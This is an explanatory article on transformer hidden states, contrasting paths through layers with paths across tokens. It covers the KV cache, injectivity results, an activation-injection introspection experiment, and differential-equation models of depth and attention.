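# Paths through layers and paths across tokens in transformer hidden states

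## The grid of hidden states and the two paths through it

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. Given a text, it computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. To do this, it produces a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers for each piece of the text at each stage of processing. These lists are the model's hidden states. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, so a sequence of hidden states traces a path. Researchers describe these paths with terms from physics and ask whether they settle down, are smooth, or are chaotic.

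Hidden states can be connected into a path in two natural ways. One path follows a single token up through the layers, and the other stays at one layer and moves from token to token. The two paths run at right angles through the same grid of vectors. Both are usually called "trajectories", but they arise from different causes, and a finding about one need not hold for the other.

### From a text to columns of vectors

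Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens are close to whole words. Other languages tend to need more tokens per word. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, about 50,000 for OpenAI's early model GPT-2, and stores a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each, called its embedding. The model first replaces each token in the text with its embedding. In the simplest designs, it then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text.

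The embeddings next pass through a stack of layers, also called blocks. A small model may have 12 layers, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 and uses vectors of 16,384 numbers (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, an earlier draft of the same textbook). Each layer has two main parts. Attention carries information from one token position to another. A small feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately.

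For position t, an attention layer computes a "query" by multiplying the vector there by a learned matrix. Two other learned matrices give a "key" and a "value" for every position. The score of position t against position j is the dot product of t's query and j's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. If position 2 scores 0 against position 1 and 1.1 against itself, the weights are about 0.25 and 0.75. In models that generate text from left to right, every position after t gets zero weight, because otherwise the model could copy the word it has to predict. A layer runs several of these computations in parallel and combines their outputs.

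A layer adds its result to the vector that came in, so the old vector remains as one term of a growing sum. The running sum at one token position is the residual stream. Write h(t, l) for the hidden state at token position t after layer l, with l = 0 for the embedding and l = L for the last layer. Then

h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + f_l( h(1, l−1), …, h(t, l−1) ),

where f_l stands for everything that layer l adds. The subscript matters for all that follows. At a given layer, the same learned weights apply at every token position, but each layer has weights of its own. A step to the right in the text stays with the same f_l, and a step upwards meets a new one.

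After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector and multiplies it by one more matrix to get a score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A complete run from the embeddings to these probabilities is called a forward pass.

### Sixteen states and two paths

Northeastern's *Week 1*, a page from a university course on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside such models), presents the transformer as a grid of states and uses the phrase "Miles Davis plays the", which a model should continue with "trumpet". Suppose each of the four words is one token and the model has three layers. The grid then holds sixteen hidden states:

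| | t = 1, "Miles" | t = 2, "Davis" | t = 3, "plays" | t = 4, "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Token to predict** | "Davis" | "plays" | "the" | "trumpet" |
| **l = 3** | h(1,3) | h(2,3) | ↑ h(3,3) | h(4,3) |
| **l = 2** | → h(1,2) | → h(2,2) | ↑→ h(3,2) | → h(4,2) |
| **l = 1** | h(1,1) | h(2,1) | ↑ h(3,1) | h(4,1) |
| **l = 0** | h(1,0) | h(2,0) | ↑ h(3,0) | h(4,0) |

The upward arrows mark a layer-axis trajectory, the four states at "plays" from its embedding to the top layer. The rightward arrows mark a token-axis trajectory, the four states that layer 2 produces along the phrase. The two trajectories share only the state h(3,2). In a real model with 126 layers, a layer-axis trajectory has 127 points however long the text is, while a token-axis trajectory gains a point with every token and can reach many thousands.

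The row of tokens to predict is offset by one position, which causes trouble in practice. The top state at position t is used to predict token t+1, so h(3,3) is in the column for "plays" but is used to predict "the". Jurafsky and Martin describe the residual stream as representing the current token in the early layers and, usually, the following token in the highest ones. A trajectory through the layers therefore starts from one word and ends near a guess about the next, and a researcher who labels states by token has to choose between the two words.

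### Writing a text and running a finished one

To generate text, a program runs the model in a loop. Each time, it performs a forward pass, computes the next token's probabilities from the top state at the last position, picks a token and appends it to the text. The loop ends when the program picks a token that marks the end. In an illustration by Jurafsky and Martin, the context "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "all". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax, and raising it gives improbable tokens a greater chance of being drawn.

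To process a new token, the model needs the keys and values of all earlier positions at every layer. These don't change once computed, so the program keeps them in memory, in the KV cache. The model then computes just one new column of the grid for each new token, from bottom to top, without changing the columns to its left.

During training, by contrast, the text already exists, and the model predicts every next token of it in parallel. The model always receives the correct history, regardless of what it predicted (Rose-Hulman course slides, 2024). This is called teacher forcing, and researchers also use it outside training when they run a model over a finished text to collect its hidden states. The model computes layer 1 for all positions, then layer 2 for all positions, and so on, so the grid fills row by row. It processes a user's prompt in the same way, even when generation follows.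 Under teacher forcing, a later position on the token axis is further on in the text, but not necessarily computed later.

The two procedures give the same hidden states for the same text, apart from rounding, because the computation at each position uses no later tokens. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) relies on this. Its experiments generate an answer of up to 512 tokens by greedy decoding, then run the prompt and answer together through a teacher-forced pass and keep the final layer's hidden states. An answer of T tokens gives a path of T+1 points: the state at the last prompt token, from which the model predicted the first token of the answer, and one state for each generated token. The last state was not used to generate the answer, because no token followed it.

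The equality no longer holds once someone changes a state. If a change to h(3,2) during generation changes the next word the model generates, the new word becomes input and every later column can differ. When the text is fixed, the change can still reach later columns through attention, but it cannot alter the words that follow.

### How long is a step?

The simplest measurement on either path is the distance between neighbouring points. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, define both distances on the same grid:

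- layer step = ‖h(t, l) − h(t, l−1)‖
- token step = ‖h(t, l) − h(t−1, l)‖

The double bars denote the ordinary length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A grid with T tokens and L layers has T × L layer steps and (T−1) × (L+1) token steps, so the Miles Davis grid has twelve of each.

An example with two tokens, one layer and two-dimensional vectors shows that the two lengths can differ. In the first case, the layer moves both tokens' vectors far, but they stay close together. In the second case, token 1's vector stays where it is and token 2's moves elsewhere.

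| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| h(1,0) and h(1,1) | (0,0) and (3,4) | (0,0) and (3,4) |
| h(2,0) and h(2,1) | (0,1) and (3,5) | (8,6) and (8,7) |
| Layer step of token 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Layer step of token 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Token step at layer 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Token step at layer 1 | 1 | √34, about 5.8 |

In the first case, the hidden states appear to change little if we measure only token steps, but a lot if we measure only layer steps. For token 2 in the second case, the opposite is true.

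There is still an exact relation between the axes. Write u(t, l) for the update h(t, l) − h(t, l−1). Subtracting one column from its neighbour gives

h(t, l) − h(t−1, l) = [ h(t, l−1) − h(t−1, l−1) ] + [ u(t, l) − u(t−1, l) ].

The gap between neighbouring tokens after a layer equals the gap before it plus the difference between their two updates. In the first case both updates are (3,4), so the gap stays the same. In the second they are (3,4) and (0,1), so the gap shrinks from (8,6) to (5,3). A layer can move every token a long way without changing any token step, provided it gives them all the same update.

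Both lengths need careful interpretation. At l = 0, the length of a token step mostly reflects which two tokens are adjacent, so Furuya and Tanimura drop that layer from their combined score. A layer step subtracts vectors from two different depths, and the same coordinate may not play the same role at both. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) addresses this by projecting all thirteen layers of a model with 768-dimensional states onto 16 shared directions. Those directions keep 82.7% of the variation in the pooled data but only 12% of the variation at layer 0, so they represent some layers much better than others. Neither length records direction, so two steps of length 5 can end 10 units from the start or back where they began.

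### States, maps and attractors

In the theory of dynamical systems, a state describes a system at one moment in enough detail to determine what happens next, or at least the probability of each outcome. A map is a rule that turns each state into its successor. For example, the map that halves a number and adds 1 turns 0 into 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and so on towards 2. The number 2 is a fixed point, because the map sends it to itself. It is also an attractor, a set of states that nearby states approach and then stay close to as the map is applied repeatedly. An attractor can be a single point, a cycle or something more complex.

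The map in this example is autonomous, meaning the same rule applies at every step. If the rule changed between steps, one rule might leave a point in place and the next might move it, so the notion of a fixed point would be much less useful.

A Lyapunov exponent measures how quickly small differences grow or shrink. If the same map starts at 0 and at 0.1, the values after one step are 1 and 1.05, so the gap has halved, and it halves again at every further step. The exponent is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the gap changes at each step, here about −0.69. A map that doubled small gaps would have an exponent of about +0.69. In general, a small gap of initial size δ is roughly δ·e^(λt) after t steps, where λ is the largest exponent. Chaos requires a positive λ and motion that stays within bounds and never repeats. When only K steps are available, the finite-time exponent is ln(final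 gap / initial gap) / K. For example, a gap that grows from 0.001 to 0.008 in three steps has a finite-time exponent of about 0.69.

These definitions fit neither path through the grid perfectly. Along the layer axis, the rule changes with every layer, so the map is non-autonomous, and it stops after a fixed number of steps. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) estimates this number at between 6 and about 100, and concludes that finite-time versions must replace attractors and Lyapunov exponents there. The column at "plays" is also only part of the system's state, which includes all positions up to that point, because the model needs h(1,1) and h(2,1) as well as h(3,1) to compute h(3,2).

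On the token axis, the weights do stay the same from step to step, which makes it more natural to talk about attractors, but it is harder to decide what counts as the state. Farid takes the state to be the whole context. Because the context grows by one token per step, the system can never return to an earlier state, and statements about loops describe only the most recent tokens. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, instead use a window of fixed length that drops its oldest entry whenever a new one arrives. This gives a deterministic map on a space of constant size, which is the setting in which the classical definitions work. It matches a running model only if tokens are chosen without randomness and the window is already full. Farid's version is closer to how people mostly use these models, but some of the theory no longer applies.

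The vector that researchers plot at one layer is only part of the state. Two runs can pass through the same h(t, l) and then separate because the rest of their contexts differ, which could not happen in a deterministic system if h(t, l) were the full state.

### Two meanings of "time"

Most of the confusion between the two paths arises because both are called trajectories. In *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, a trajectory is the movement of a token's state through the layers, and time is the layer number. (The "token" there is a vocabulary entry, whose state is averaged over its occurrences.) In *The Geometry of Thought*, a trajectory is a sequence of final-layer states along an answer, and time is the number of tokens generated. Both papers date from 2026, and both store a trajectory as an ordered list of vectors. The sentence "the trajectory moves in small steps" could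 describe either path, but in the first case of the toy example it is true of only one of them.

Several authors have named the two axes to distinguish them. Jaca and colleagues call the path of the newest token's state across generation steps, at a fixed layer, "horizontal", and the path of one token through the layers of a single forward pass "vertical". They use the horizontal path to study divergence between runs and the vertical path to study how each part of a layer amplifies or damps a disturbance. Furuya and Tanimura call change across tokens "temporal" and change across layers "spatial", which conflicts with the usage in work that treats depth as time.

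Farid prefers to say that a language model has three clocks, which count layers, training steps and generated tokens. The clocks are nested, because generating each token takes a full pass through the layers, and both processes use the weights set by training. The training clock does not advance along either path through the grid, since neither a forward pass nor generating an answer changes the weights.

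The directions and the clocks do not match exactly. "Horizontal" and "vertical" describe which hidden states a researcher has lined up, while a clock describes a process that is running. When a model processes a finished novel under teacher forcing, every layer has a horizontal path thousands of points long, but the generation clock does not advance because the model is not generating tokens.

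## Which hidden states can influence which

The layer formula determines which states in the grid can affect which others. It makes h(t, l) depend on states at layer l−1, which depend in turn on layer l−2, and so on down to the embeddings. If the text is fixed, a state at an earlier position can therefore affect h(t, l) only from a lower layer. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, write the set of earlier states within reach of h(t, l) as

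R(t, l) = { (t′, l′) : t′ < t and l′ < l }.

Influence travels straight up, or up and to the right. It never travels along a row.

### Neighbours without contact

In the "Miles Davis plays the" grid, h(4,2) depends on six states in the first three columns, the ones at layers 0 and 1, and on the two states below it in its own column. Its left-hand neighbour h(3,2) is not among them. At position 4, the model uses h(3,2) only to compute h(4,3). Suppose a researcher overwrites one state in the "plays" column and then runs the rest of the model:

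| State overwritten | What can change if the text is fixed | What else can change during generation |
|---|---|---|
| h(3,1) | h(3,2), h(3,3), h(4,2), h(4,3) | h(4,0), h(4,1) |
| h(3,2) | h(3,3), h(4,3) | h(4,0), h(4,1), h(4,2) |
| h(3,3) | nothing else in the grid | all of column 4 |

The last column of the table applies only if the program chooses a different fourth token. h(3,2) can affect h(4,2) only in this way. A change in h(3,2) has to pass through the remaining layers at position 3 and alter the output probabilities enough to change the chosen token. The new token's embedding then becomes h(4,0), and the difference passes up through the layers to h(4,2). Under teacher forcing, h(3,2) cannot affect h(4,2) at all, because the fourth token is fixed in advance.

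The top layer is the extreme case, because no later layer takes its states as input. *The Geometry of Thought* plots final-layer states from a teacher-forced pass, so no point on such a path affects any other. The path still records a real resemblance between neighbouring states, which arises partly because the model computes them with the same weights from largely the same earlier states. Similarly, a barometer's readings at noon and one o'clock are usually close because the same weather produced both, but pushing the needle at noon does not change the later reading. Resemblance between neighbouring states on a token-axis path at any fixed layer has the same kind of explanation.

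Along the layer axis, by contrast, each state in a column is a direct cause of the next. The state h(t, l−1) enters h(t, l) both as the old term in the running sum and as an input to f_l. Earlier columns also contribute to h(t, l).

Training is fast because hidden states in the same layer don't depend on each other, so a transformer can compute a whole layer for all tokens at once. Wang and colleagues point out that this independence doesn't speed up generation, where each token has to be produced before the next one can be processed.

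### Fifteen bits back to the bottom

A token chosen from a vocabulary of V possibilities carries at most log₂ V bits, or about 15.6 bits for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. The top-layer state used to choose the token has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2. At 16 bits each, they take up 12,288 bits, nearly 800 times as much. The gap is wider in bigger models because the limit for a token grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. In Llama 3.1 405B, a state vector takes up 262,144 bits, while a token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 carries at most 17 bits.

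Both figures are upper limits. A token carries 15.6 bits only if all 50,257 tokens are equally likely. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" has a probability of 0.44, so someone who already knew the probabilities would learn about 1.2 bits from seeing it chosen. When the program samples, the choice also depends partly on a random number generator, which is unrelated to the hidden state. The 12,288-bit figure counts every pattern the vector could hold, including patterns that no text produces and differences that don't affect the output.

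Because of the bottleneck, a small change to h(t, l) under greedy decoding has no effect on h(t+1, l) unless it changes which token ranks first. If it does, h(t+1, l) changes by the full effect of replacing one token with the other. The idea of a small disturbance that grows or shrinks by some factor at each step along a row therefore doesn't fit this link.

### The wide route through the cache

Much more information can pass from one column to higher layers of the next through the stored keys and values. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, report a key-value cache of 2.18 gigabytes for 4,096 tokens in Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, or about half a megabyte (over four million bits) per token.

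The cache can carry a lot of information between tokens, but only to higher layers. Wang and colleagues call its contents "depth-frozen", meaning that the model can use what it computed at layer l only in layers above l, and it never caches the top layer's output. Each read from the cache moves information up at least one layer, so a chain of influence that never passes through a generated token has at most L links, however long the text is. To process an intermediate result again from the first layer, a standard model has to write it out as tokens. This is why written step-by-step reasoning can support longer computations than one forward pass, and why Wang and colleagues built a model that also feeds the top state back in.

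Within these limits, information can take many routes. Janus's 2025 post "How information flows through transformers" counts them. Information that rises n layers and moves m positions to the right can take these steps in any order, so there are C(m+n, n) routes, the number of ways to choose which n of the m+n steps go up. This counts routes from one layer's stored keys and values to the attention input of a higher layer. Between two hidden states there is one fewer read, because every move to the right also goes up a layer, so the number is C(m+n−1, n−1). There are ten routes from h(1,0) to h(4,3), and about 470 trillion from an embedding to the top state 100 tokens later in a 12-layer model. There are no routes between two states in the same row, where n is 0.

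The routes all run through the same limited set of vectors, so their number is a poor guide to how much information gets through. janus used that number to argue that the architecture permits a model to report on its own earlier internal states. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model actually does so, using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers.

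Pearson-Vogel and colleagues built on Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which reported that some models can notice when a researcher adds a concept to their activations. They first extracted a hidden-state vector for each of nine concepts, such as death, truth and programming. They added one of these vectors at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed the prewritten opening turn of a conversation. Then they removed the vector, kept the cache, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. The text was the same with and without the injection, so any difference in the answer had to come through the cache.

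With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to only 0.3%. When the prompt also included a summary of janus's argument and the abstract of the earlier study, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. Yes-rates alone are weak evidence, because the injection also shifted answers by up to 25.8 percentage points on some unrelated questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In a more convincing test, the researchers gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of the nine concepts and read its choice of number from a late layer. With the best of 24 prompts, the choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17. The model almost always identified programming but never identified cats or bread.

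Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that something absent from the text reached a later answer. They do not claim that the model monitors its own thinking, and the causal structure does not depend on whether it does. The timing also agrees with the reachability rule, which allows the injected concept to appear in later columns only above the lowest altered layer, since the detection signal became visible at around layer 48.

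### The text, the cache and the full state

The text so far, which Farid takes as the state, is a full state in ordinary generation because the next token's probabilities depend on nothing else. At about 15 bits per token, 4,096 tokens of LLaMA-2 text fit in less than 8 kilobytes, while the cache the model computes from them takes 2.18 gigabytes. The cache contains no information that the text lacks, but it saves the model from repeating earlier computation.

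Oren and colleagues turn the cache into a state in the formal sense. A recurrent neural network, the older kind of language model, keeps a hidden vector and updates it with each new token. They describe a transformer as a recurrent network whose state is a table that gains a row with every token. In the notation used here, with C(t, l) for the keys and values of layer l at positions 1 to t, their rule is

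( h(t, l), C(t, l) ) = F_l( h(t, l−1), C(t−1, l) ).

The function F_l is the same at every token. Across all layers, the cache and the newest token determine the next cache and the next set of probabilities. This gives the autonomous map that a single row of hidden states lacks. The description holds whether a program stores the keys and values or recomputes them each time. But the cache, like Farid's context, keeps growing, so it never returns to an earlier state.

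Oren and colleagues kept the state at a fixed size by limiting the number of rows in the table and, at each step, dropping the row that received the least attention. On a collection of full-length books, three models with an eighth of the rows stayed within 0.4 points of their normal perplexity (a measure of prediction error). Answering questions about details in long documents required half of the rows. A fixed-size state is therefore nearly enough for some purposes, but which rows are safe to drop depends on what comes later.

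The text and the cache are equivalent only if nobody has altered the hidden states. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, an online post by vgel, Vaněk and colleagues about the injection experiment, argues that the keys and values act as a persistent hidden state within a conversation. It adds that a provider can discard the cache and recompute it without any difference to the model. That is true of an ordinary run but not of their own experiment, because rebuilding the cache from the text alone would remove the injected concept. Continuing the altered run requires the altered cache, since the text no longer determines what happens next.

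### Can a single token be the state?

An earlier attempt to describe generation as a dynamical system used a much smaller state, a single token. In January 2023, participants in a seminar on janus's view of language models as simulators proposed a "semiotic physics" to study generated text much as physics studies motion. They defined a trajectory as a sequence of tokens. A transition rule assigns next-token probabilities to a trajectory, a sampling procedure picks one token, and an evolution operator appends it.

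Several readers objected in the comments. One wanted to call the whole sequence the state, so that a trajectory would be a list of sequences, each one token longer than the last. Another noted that if the token is the state, the next step no longer depends on the current state alone, and the mathematics becomes very hard. A third said that the latest symbol may be all there is to know about the present in a record of coin tosses, but not when someone is writing out the digits of pi, because the digit that follows a 1 depends on how far they have got. The same reader thought that even the full text might be too little to count as the state of a story, because the storyteller may have in mind a blue dress that the text never mentions.

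The proposal's author replied that the definitions kept the mathematics cleaner and matched a geometric intuition. In a first-order system, the state is the current point and does not include the path that led there. The author argued that the state is still the current point in a higher-order system, although the dynamics also depend on the direction from which the system arrived.

This is a reasonable account of what people plot, but it doesn't make the token a state in the sense used in dynamical systems theory. A pendulum at the bottom of its swing may be moving left or right, so physicists include both position and velocity in its state. Similarly, a language model's state has to include all the past tokens that the next prediction depends on, which means the whole context. The proposal's formulas already work this way. The transition rule takes a whole trajectory as its input, and the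 evolution operator turns one trajectory into a longer one.

The choice of state affects what counts as an attractor. The seminar group had one of OpenAI's early models produce strings of coin flips, written as 0s and 1s. After four or five identical symbols in a row, the model tended to keep repeating that symbol. A context that ends in a long run of 0s is therefore hard to leave. If the state is only the latest token, "0" itself looks like a fixed point, even though the model had earlier produced a 0 and then a 1.

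A dispute over one of the group's propositions involved the same fact. The proposition was that the probability of any particular sequence falls to zero as the sequence gets longer. This would be true if the chance of a further 0 after a 0 were a fixed number below 1, because repeated multiplication by that number leads to zero. But a model's confidence can rise with each repetition. If the factors are 1 − 1/4, 1 − 1/9, 1 − 1/16 and so on, every one is below 1 but the product never falls below one half. A commenter raised a counterexample of this type, and in February the author added a condition that keeps the probabilities a fixed distance below 1. The author concedes in the revised post that a model caught in a strong loop may violate this condition. A finite context removes the difficulty in principle, because there are then only finitely many contexts and a softmax never assigns any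 token a probability of exactly 1.

### Can a single vector be the state?

Papers on hidden-state trajectories often make a less drastic choice and treat one vector per token as the state. Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *ControlJEPA*, define h(t) as the final-layer state at position t and write

h(t+1) = F( h(t), x(t+1) ),

where x(t+1) is the next token, taken from the training text. If this is a statement about causes, it is wrong for a standard transformer. Under teacher forcing a final-layer state has no influence on any other state, so a researcher could replace h(t) with random numbers and the model would compute exactly the same h(t+1). The arguments it really needs, the lower-layer states of all the earlier tokens, are missing from F.

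The method in *ControlJEPA* does not depend on the equation. It adds a penalty during training to keep the path close to a straight line between two chosen states. For each position, it computes V(t), the squared distance from the line divided by the squared distance between the two end states. It penalizes the model when V(t+1) exceeds γV(t) + τ, where γ and τ are fixed and γ is below 1. If V(t+1) never exceeds this limit, V never exceeds τ/(1−γ). The same bound holds for any sequence of numbers that starts at zero and stays within the limit, regardless of what produced it. In setting up this part of the theory, *ControlJEPA* also lists the preceding hidden states among the outside influences on each step, which is closer to how the network works.

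A better defence of the single vector is that F could exist as a mathematical function even if it doesn't describe how the model computes h(t+1), provided h(t) contains enough information to determine h(t+1). Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove something very close to this condition in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They show that any two different texts within the context length almost surely have different end states, where the end state r(s) of a text s is the final-layer state at its last token. If so, the end state identifies the entire text that led to it.

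The result is surprising because many parts of a transformer discard information. For example, normalization maps a vector and its double to practically the same output. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) accordingly says that typical language models are not invertible in the strict sense, and reserves the word for cases where someone can find an inverse in practice. This is compatible with the result because a model's inputs are texts, which form a finite set, rather than all the vectors its components could receive. Similarly, squaring sends 2 and −2 to the same number, but sends 1, 2 and 3 to different numbers.

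The proof fixes two texts, s and s′, and treats the squared distance between r(s) and r(s′) as a function of the model's weights. With the usual components, this function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. A single choice of weights that makes r(s) and r(s′) differ rules out the first case. If the texts differ in their last token, one can choose weights that switch off everything except the embeddings. If they differ earlier, one can set an attention head to attend to the first mismatch and copy it forward. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of making r(s) and r(s′) equal. Since there are only finitely many pairs of texts, the probability that this happens for any pair is also zero.

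Nikolaou and colleagues show that the probability of a collision remains zero after any finite number of training steps, using standard gradient descent with a step size between 0 and 1. This is because a step can stretch and bend regions of weight space but cannot flatten a region with volume into one without. The exceptions are models deliberately built to have collisions, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

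They also looked for collisions in existing models. Among 100,000 texts, or about five billion pairs, they found none in any of six models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two closest states were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last, far above the collision threshold of 0.000001. For GPT-2 and one of Google's Gemma models, they took the ten texts with the closest end states and tried every possible next token after each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions. These pairs are still a tiny sample of all possible texts, so the argument relies mainly on the proof.

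### What a lookup rule is worth

With this theorem, a closed rule for one vector does exist:

F( h, x ) = r( r⁻¹(h) followed by x ).

To apply the rule, one finds the text whose end state is h, appends the new token, and runs the model on the result. The rule is correct, but it requires recovering the whole text, which the single vector was meant to replace.

The first step is also impractical. Nikolaou and colleagues present an algorithm that recovers a text exactly from hidden states, but it needs a layer's states at every position, which form a complete token-axis path. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first state, then does the same for each later token. For 20 tokens of GPT-2 text, this takes at most about a million trials. With a gradient to suggest good candidates, it took 28 seconds on average and made no errors. The end state alone contains the text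 in principle, but trial and error would have to search some 10⁹⁴ texts to recover it, and they leave an efficient method to future work.

The theorem also doesn't limit how strongly F reacts to small differences. Suppose a machine stores a list of digits from 1 to 9 as one decimal number, with the newest digit first. A 3 followed by nine 5s becomes 0.5555555553, and a 7 followed by nine 5s becomes 0.5555555557. Different lists always give different numbers, so the storage is injective. If the next input is a question mark, the machine outputs the first digit it received. The outputs are 3 and 7, so a gap of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ has become a gap of 4 in one step, which corresponds to a finite-time exponent of about 23. Anyone who took the number to be the full state would diagnose extreme sensitivity to initial conditions, even though a machine that kept the digits in a list would produce the same outputs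 by looking up the first one.

A transformer has such a list in its cache. If two long documents differ only in a password on the first page, their end states many pages later need not differ by much, because the model can retrieve the password from the cache when a question calls for it. The states after the question may then be far apart. F may still be smooth in a formal sense, since a smooth function can pass through any finite set of points, but it would have to be extremely steep here because it leaves out the cache.

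The theorem also treats hidden states as exact real numbers, but models round them. At 16 bits per number, a 768-number vector has 2^12,288 possible values. There are more possible GPT-2 texts of 787 tokens than that, and GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens, so some pairs of texts must share an end state at this precision. Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, so a search through ordinary prose would not find such pairs. Nikolaou and colleagues tested models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits and found no collisions there either. End states for realistic text seem to be distinct, but the differences may be too small to use.

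In some cases a compact closed rule does exist. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* studies models trained on the output of small random processes, one of which repeatedly emits a 0, a 1 and a random digit, in that order. An ideal observer who doesn't know where in the cycle the process is can keep three probabilities, one for each possible next stage, and update them using only their current values and the new symbol. An observer who starts at one third each and sees 1, 0, 1 can be certain that a random digit comes next. If a model's hidden states encode these probabilities, the vectors along a row follow a simple rule of the form F(h(t), x(t+1)) that doesn't need to recover the text. But the model still computes the probabilities at each position from the lower layers of the columns to its left, so overwriting them in the top state at one position would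 not change them at the next.

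## What has been proved about idealized models of each axis

A trained transformer has billions of learned parameters, so exact results about its long-run behaviour are very hard to prove. Mathematicians therefore study simpler systems that keep part of its structure. On the layer axis, they replace the stack of layers with a differential equation, often one that includes only attention. On the token axis, they treat generation as a random process on texts. The theorems are exact for these simplified systems, but only experiments can show how much of a real model behaves the same way.

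### Layers as steps of a differential equation

A differential equation dx/ds = φ(x, s) gives the velocity of a point x at every time s. Euler's method approximates the solution by dividing the time from 0 to 1 into N equal steps and adding 1/N times the current velocity to x at each step. For dx/ds = x, starting at 1, one step gives 2, two steps give 2.25 and four give about 2.44, while the true value at s = 1 is about 2.72. A residual layer also adds an update to the current vector, so Farid reads that update as an Euler step of length 1, with the layer number as time.

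This reading fits every residual stack, so it implies nothing by itself. The harder question is whether the hidden states stay close to a smooth solution as the stack gets deeper. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, studied networks without attention whose update is x(n+1) = x(n) + f(x(n), θ(n))/N, where N is the number of layers and θ(n) stands for the weights of layer n. They choose a velocity that varies smoothly with depth and agrees with the network at every layer. If y is the solution of that equation, then

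‖x(n) − y(n/N)‖ ≤ C(N) · (e^K − 1) / (2KN),

where K limits how strongly the velocity depends on position and C(N) is a bound on the acceleration. If neighbouring layers have similar weights, C(N) stays bounded and the error shrinks like 1/N. If the weights jump by a fixed amount from layer to layer, the velocity may have to change by a fixed amount in a time of 1/N. C(N) then grows with N, and the bound no longer shrinks.

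Suppose the weights alternate between −1 and 1 and each layer outputs θ². The output is always 1, so the network moves by exactly 1. A smooth version that slides the weight from −1 to 1 and back moves by only 1/3, the average of θ² along the way. The end points therefore differ by 2/3 however many layers there are. This gap comes from interpolating the weights, and interpolating the outputs instead would give perfect agreement. But Sander and colleagues also trained a 300-layer network to compute −x²/2, and paths from different inputs crossed. Solutions of a differential equation with a smooth velocity cannot cross, because each point has only one velocity at each time.

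Training can preserve initial smoothness. Sander and colleagues prove this for linear layers, when the initial error is small and the weights of neighbouring layers start within a constant times 1/N of each other. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (Marion, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for nonlinear networks trained by gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

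Standard practice, however, is to draw each layer's initial weights independently. With L layers and random steps of size 1/L, the steps mostly cancel and add up to only about 1/√L, which shrinks to zero as L grows. For the noise to have a lasting effect, each step must be about 1/√L, and the limit is then a stochastic differential equation, in which noise acts on the state continuously. *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022) proves this for residual networks, and *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026) studies the noisy limit for transformers. The limit can again be an ordinary differential equation if the layers also become infinitely wide, because the random differences then average out. *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (2026) reviews results of this type and notes that earlier ones assumed plain gradient descent or gradient flow, while most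 large language models are trained with the AdamW optimizer.

Trained weights may not satisfy the assumptions of these idealized models. *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks* (2021) examined networks of up to 9,100 layers and notes that nothing guarantees that weights vary smoothly with depth after training. A follow-up, *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (2022), reports that trained weights scale with depth very differently from what the differential-equation literature assumes. Both papers study residual networks in general, so they give reason to question these assumptions for language models but do not test them there.

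With attention, the velocity of one token depends on the others. According to *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026), the limit for a transformer is an equation for the whole distribution of tokens, whereas an ordinary residual network has a separate equation for each vector. So a single column of the grid does not follow its own equation, even in the ideal limit.

### Attention as attraction on a sphere

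With all tokens in the equation, one can ask where they end up. Borjan Geshkovski and colleagues set out a model for this in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023). Each token is a point on a sphere of radius 1, which stands in for normalization, and the points attract one another. With s for depth and β for the sharpness of attention, token i moves according to

dx_i/ds = P_i( Σ_j w_ij x_j ),  w_ij = e^(β⟨x_i, x_j⟩) / Σ_k e^(β⟨x_i, x_k⟩).

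The weights w_ij are a softmax over dot products, as in ordinary attention. P_i removes the part of the average that points along x_i, so the token stays on the sphere as it moves.

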